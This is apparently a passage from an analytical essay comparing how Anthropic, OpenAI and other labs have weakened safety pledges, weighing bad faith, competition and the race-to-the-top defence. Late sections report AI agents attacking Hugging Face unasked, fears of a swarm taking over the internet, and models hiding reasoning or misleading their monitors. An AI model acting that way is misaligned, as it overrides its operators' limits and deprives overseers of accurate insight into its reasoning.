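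Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. But he defends the new policy enthusiastically, arguing mainly that the old one had begun to distort the company's judgement. Once a model crossed the next thresholds, the old policy would have required security against state-backed attackers, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without pausing, perhaps for years. That gave staff a reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed those thresholds.

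He also says that a tested model can stay in a grey zone for a long time, where nobody can show that the risk is either low or high. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk from Opus 4 had been high. A company that paused on such inconclusive evidence might only appear to be raising a false alarm.

Karnofsky's account also contains some of the best evidence for the old approach, since it suggests that the earlier promises changed what Anthropic did. He believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for weapons without something very like the policy, because the deadline forced many busy teams to cooperate. He doubts this would have worked for ASL-4, where the goals were too remote.

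The timing of the rewrite looks suspicious. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation. But Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for about a year, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though the policy had not required one.

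Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but then warmed to it. They worry that Anthropic has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic will be judging its own work. But the company did not lower any existing protection, and they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company won't follow. They had already thought a real pause unlikely, which makes the loss smaller but also reflects poorly on the original promise.

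Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had read an early draft. He told *TIME* that the change was understandable but took it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the technology. He also worried that without clear thresholds the danger could build gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. METR has a stake in this kind of policy because it helped devise it in 2023.

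### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 stated that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but did not commit it to pausing. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Versions 3.3 and 3.4 followed in May and July. Version 3.4 was still current on 12 November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) examined what had happened to the threshold for automated research.

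Anthropic counts that threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain overall, then a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

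In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed".

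On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. As with the ASL-4 promise, Anthropic disclosed this in a document that few members of the public would read.

This threshold grew out of one called AI R&D-5 in the old policy, which would have required safeguards beyond ASL-3. Had version 2.2 still applied, Anthropic might soon have had to add those safeguards, pause, or publicly invoke the escape clause, though perhaps not yet, because the company says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't meet the threshold. Under version 3.4 it must provide the research, logging and reports in the last row of the table. The promise to hold back was therefore a revised commitment, which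 Anthropic withdrew less than nine months before it might have had to act on it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on 30 November the company did delay training its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei presented the delay as voluntary.

### How the evidence compares with that on OpenAI

Anyone can check most of these findings against the dated policies on Anthropic's website, but the findings about Altman's assurances on safety reviews depended on witnesses such as Murati.

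The conduct differs too. Lovely and *TIME* found promises that Anthropic had weakened or withdrawn, and perhaps one missed deadline, but they did not report anyone at the company falsely claiming that a model had passed a review. That counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, but reporters can't learn what executives told their board in private by comparing published policies, and neither Lovely nor *TIME* had anything like Sutskever's memos.

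## Does the gap show bad faith, competitive pressure or a defensible strategy?

The reporters mostly agree about what happened but explain it differently. Hao blames the mission to build AGI, which she thinks can be used to justify almost anything. Hagey's biography centres on Altman's character and on a board that couldn't restrain him, while Lovely stresses the economics of the race. The companies answer that racing carefully is the responsible choice when others won't stop. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same company, but each gives different reasons to expect its promises to hold or fail.

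### The mission as an excuse

Hao compares OpenAI with the European colonial empires. According to Deck's review, *The True Threat of OpenAI* (2025), she argues that the company uses talk of future abundance to justify growing as fast as it can. She also argues that this growth takes labour and natural resources from most of the world to enrich a few American companies and individuals. In her view, the result is a "modern-day colonial world order" led by OpenAI.

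AI companies need ever more resources because models improve predictably with more training data, more computing power and a larger size, as OpenAI helped to establish. They also need people to clean up what the models produce. ChatGPT's filters, one of its safety features, depended on workers such as Mophat Okinyi, a contractor in Nairobi who had to review 15,000 pieces of text a month for less than $13 a day. Much of the text described sexual violence, and the work sent him into a depression.

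Hao's theory also covers secrecy. Deck recounts that OpenAI stopped publishing much of how it built its models, while Altman and other leaders said they were protecting humanity rather than trade secrets. None of this requires anyone to be lying. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* describes a company that still believes its quest is noble and bends ethical norms because of that belief.

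If Hao is right, we should expect a company to invoke its mission when that brings in money or reduces scrutiny, and to ignore it when it becomes expensive. OpenAI's failure to deliver the computing power it promised its Superalignment team fits that pattern. A company voluntarily giving up money or power would be evidence against her view.

A serious objection to Hao's argument is that she does not treat AGI as a real possibility, so she can't weigh the case for racing. If someone will build machines smarter than people anyway, it matters a great deal who does so first, perhaps even more than bad working conditions do. That possibility has become harder to dismiss since her book came out. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased version of Claude.

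Hao answers that the harms have already arrived and that people can get the benefits another way. She proposes smaller models built for specific tasks, with fair pay for the people who label the data. Her example is a small Indigenous-led project in New Zealand that uses AI to revive the Māori language. That is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks society must choose between AGI and no AI, but it leaves open what a cautious company should do when its rivals are going to build AGI anyway. Still, her account of how OpenAI acquires data and power doesn't depend on AGI being impossible, because a company can use a real danger as an excuse.

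### One man, or the economics of the race

Hagey's evidence is mostly about Altman, including his false assurances on safety reviews and the remark he wrongly attributed to McCauley. It also covers the board, which had the legal power to dismiss him but saw him return within days. If this explanation is right, OpenAI would have kept its promises more closely under a more candid chief executive, or under directors whose decisions were not reversed. That is fairly easy to test by comparing OpenAI with AI companies that have different leaders.

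Lovely's explanation doesn't depend on executives being dishonest. If the rewards of winning and the consequences of falling behind drive the companies' behaviour, replacing the people in charge will change little, and Lovely argues for stopping the race. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes a similar economic argument that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made in July 2024. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns, and that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

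Nineteen months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, citing its competitors. A prediction is better evidence than an explanation thought up afterwards, though this one was vague about when the policies would be dropped and how much of them would survive.

### The companies' defence

The companies say that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one will take the lead. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that without global coordination a slowdown could let the "least cautious" catch up, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had said earlier in the year that a slower pace would be safer but that they couldn't slow down alone, according to Semafor.

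Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a more ambitious version, the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic develops and publishes safety methods, other companies adopt them, and the industry becomes safer than it would have been without Anthropic. Competition for staff is supposed to encourage adoption. Amodei says that he asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

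This strategy works only if the careful company reduces the danger by more than it adds by speeding everyone up. Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". As an invented example, suppose a careless company, left to lead alone, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful rival then joins and has an even chance of taking the lead. If the competition makes both hurry a little, the risk might be 6% with the careful company ahead and 12% with the careless one ahead, or 9% overall. If both hurry more, the risks might be 8% and 16%, or 12% overall, which is worse than if the careful company had stayed out, even though it is still twice as safe as its rival.

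The defence is hard to refute because nobody knows the real numbers. A company can also use it whether or not it is leading. A leader can say it must stay ahead to get the others to improve, and Amodei adds in a footnote that the approach still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but Anthropic would be the judge of that. The defence would have better support if rivals copied the careful company's safeguards, or if that company gave up some of its lead to work on safety.

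### Similar retreats under different leaders

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, provides the best test of whether the problem is Altman. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some of the companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The reviewers called this "moving goalposts", and WBUR reported the finding in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

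The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its panel includes several people who are very worried about advanced AI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out. That is a good reason not to rely heavily on the grades, which were a C+ for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The finding about the pledges is more reliable because the companies publish their safety policies and anyone can compare the versions.

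Altman can't be the main reason that three companies he doesn't run retreated in the same direction. Strictly, dependence on outside investors can't be the main reason either, because Google and Meta make large profits from advertising and need investors much less than a loss-making start-up does. A simpler explanation fits all four companies, which is that none of them wanted to be held back while the others carried on. Hao could reply that the desire for dominance came first and that competition is only the form it takes. The review can't settle that, because all four companies were both ambitious and competing with each other.

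It is also awkward for the Race to the Top. Five of the companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, so the practice did spread, and Anthropic's first place suggests that its claim to be more careful is partly true. But all four companies the reviewers named had weakened the most demanding promise in those frameworks, which was to stop even if nobody else does.

Altman's character still matters in explaining the false assurances. Competition can explain why he might have wanted GPT-4 Turbo out quickly, but not why he falsely told Murati that the lawyers had exempted it from review.

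### The calls to slow down

For much of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would slow down if others did. In June, as both prepared to go public, Anthropic proposed a worldwide pause in work on the most advanced AI, provided no competitor used the pause to get ahead. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) noted that few people expected anyone to meet that condition soon. OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary.

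In August, without waiting for such a body, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra and paused some other work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of danger in its own safety framework, which it was also rewriting. Days earlier, Anthropic had said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Toner, who had voted to fire Altman in 2023, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. If he is right, competition for staff can push a company towards caution, much as Amodei claims.

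By early September the companies seemed to have swapped roles. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was warning customers that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic was advertising 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Anthropic was plainly using convenience as a selling point, though fewer interventions may simply mean fewer false alarms.

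On the weekend of 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that the industry must slow down for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and during testing a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He wrote that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

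Altman and Musk backed the Anthropic chief's call to slow the AI race. Ingham (2026), in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*, also reported that OpenAI was putting off its stock listing until 2027. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understood the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

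Two weeks later, an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), suggested that the companies wanted public favour before the midterm elections, money from their share offerings, and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of extinction was again crowding out present dangers such as the military use of AI, a view close to Hao's. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to the company's recent pause in training its most advanced models and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

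OpenAI's delayed listing is some evidence against the most cynical reading. If its warnings were mainly meant to promote its shares, it was odd to postpone the sale. But the Associated Press described the stock market as jittery, and OpenAI may have had ordinary financial reasons to wait. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November.

Karpf (2026) made a better criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that Anthropic was winning the race and that a company in that position shouldn't be trusted to police it. This criticism holds even if Amodei is sincere. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that binds everyone equally leaves the leader in front, so Anthropic gives up little by asking for one, and the request is weak evidence about its motives.

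Amodei denies trying to write rules that protect his company. In August, according to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic worked hard to propose rules that would put the leading AI companies at a disadvantage. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

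Meanwhile, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported on 5 November that METR had found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redactions are a sensible precaution if one accepts the company's strategy, but Hao's readers will recognise them as secrecy in the name of safety.

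Anthropic also described its speed-up differently to the public and to METR. The public version of its August Risk Report put the speed-up below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was not false, because it matched the company's central estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it left out a doubt that readers would have wanted to know about.

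### The warning from inside the companies

Mills published her report on 24 November, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. The models had become hard to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or showed the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

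OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

The sources were unnamed and Axios published no test records, so outsiders can't check how dangerous the models were or how many employees shared the concern. Two dozen people is a lot for a story like this, but a small fraction of the two companies' staff. The charge about profit is also a fear about what executives will do, and the companies were still holding the models back as of that date. If they release them later, it will matter most what changed in the meantime.

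One option under discussion was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies permanently and sell only some of their capabilities. That might well be safer than releasing the models, but it would also leave a few companies in sole possession of the most powerful technology in the world, with safety as the reason, as one would expect from Hao's theory.

Anthropic has since taken some steps. The training delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced on 30 November was mainly meant to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making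 later models more capable. It has also begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's.

These steps involved some sacrifice, which is evidence against the warnings being only marketing. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year. The delay also weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone. A leading company can delay by roughly the length of its lead without falling behind, and Anthropic has now shown that it will give up some of its lead.

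### Sincerity and racing

People who think AI could kill everyone, and that somebody else will build it regardless, have a reason to build it first and more carefully. People who think the danger is invented also have a reason to build it first, because it could make them a fortune. Both groups will raise billions, release models quickly and resist commitments that don't also bind their competitors, so this behavior is poor evidence that Altman or Amodei doesn't believe the warnings. If they do believe them, that is also poor evidence that racing is wise.

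Telling directors that a model has passed a review when it hasn't doesn't help a careful company stay ahead of a careless one, and it takes away the directors' chance to object. Competitive pressure explains the temptation to do this but doesn't excuse it. False assurances do the most damage to the companies' own defence, which depends on the leading developer being the careful one, because the people checking can't know whether it is.
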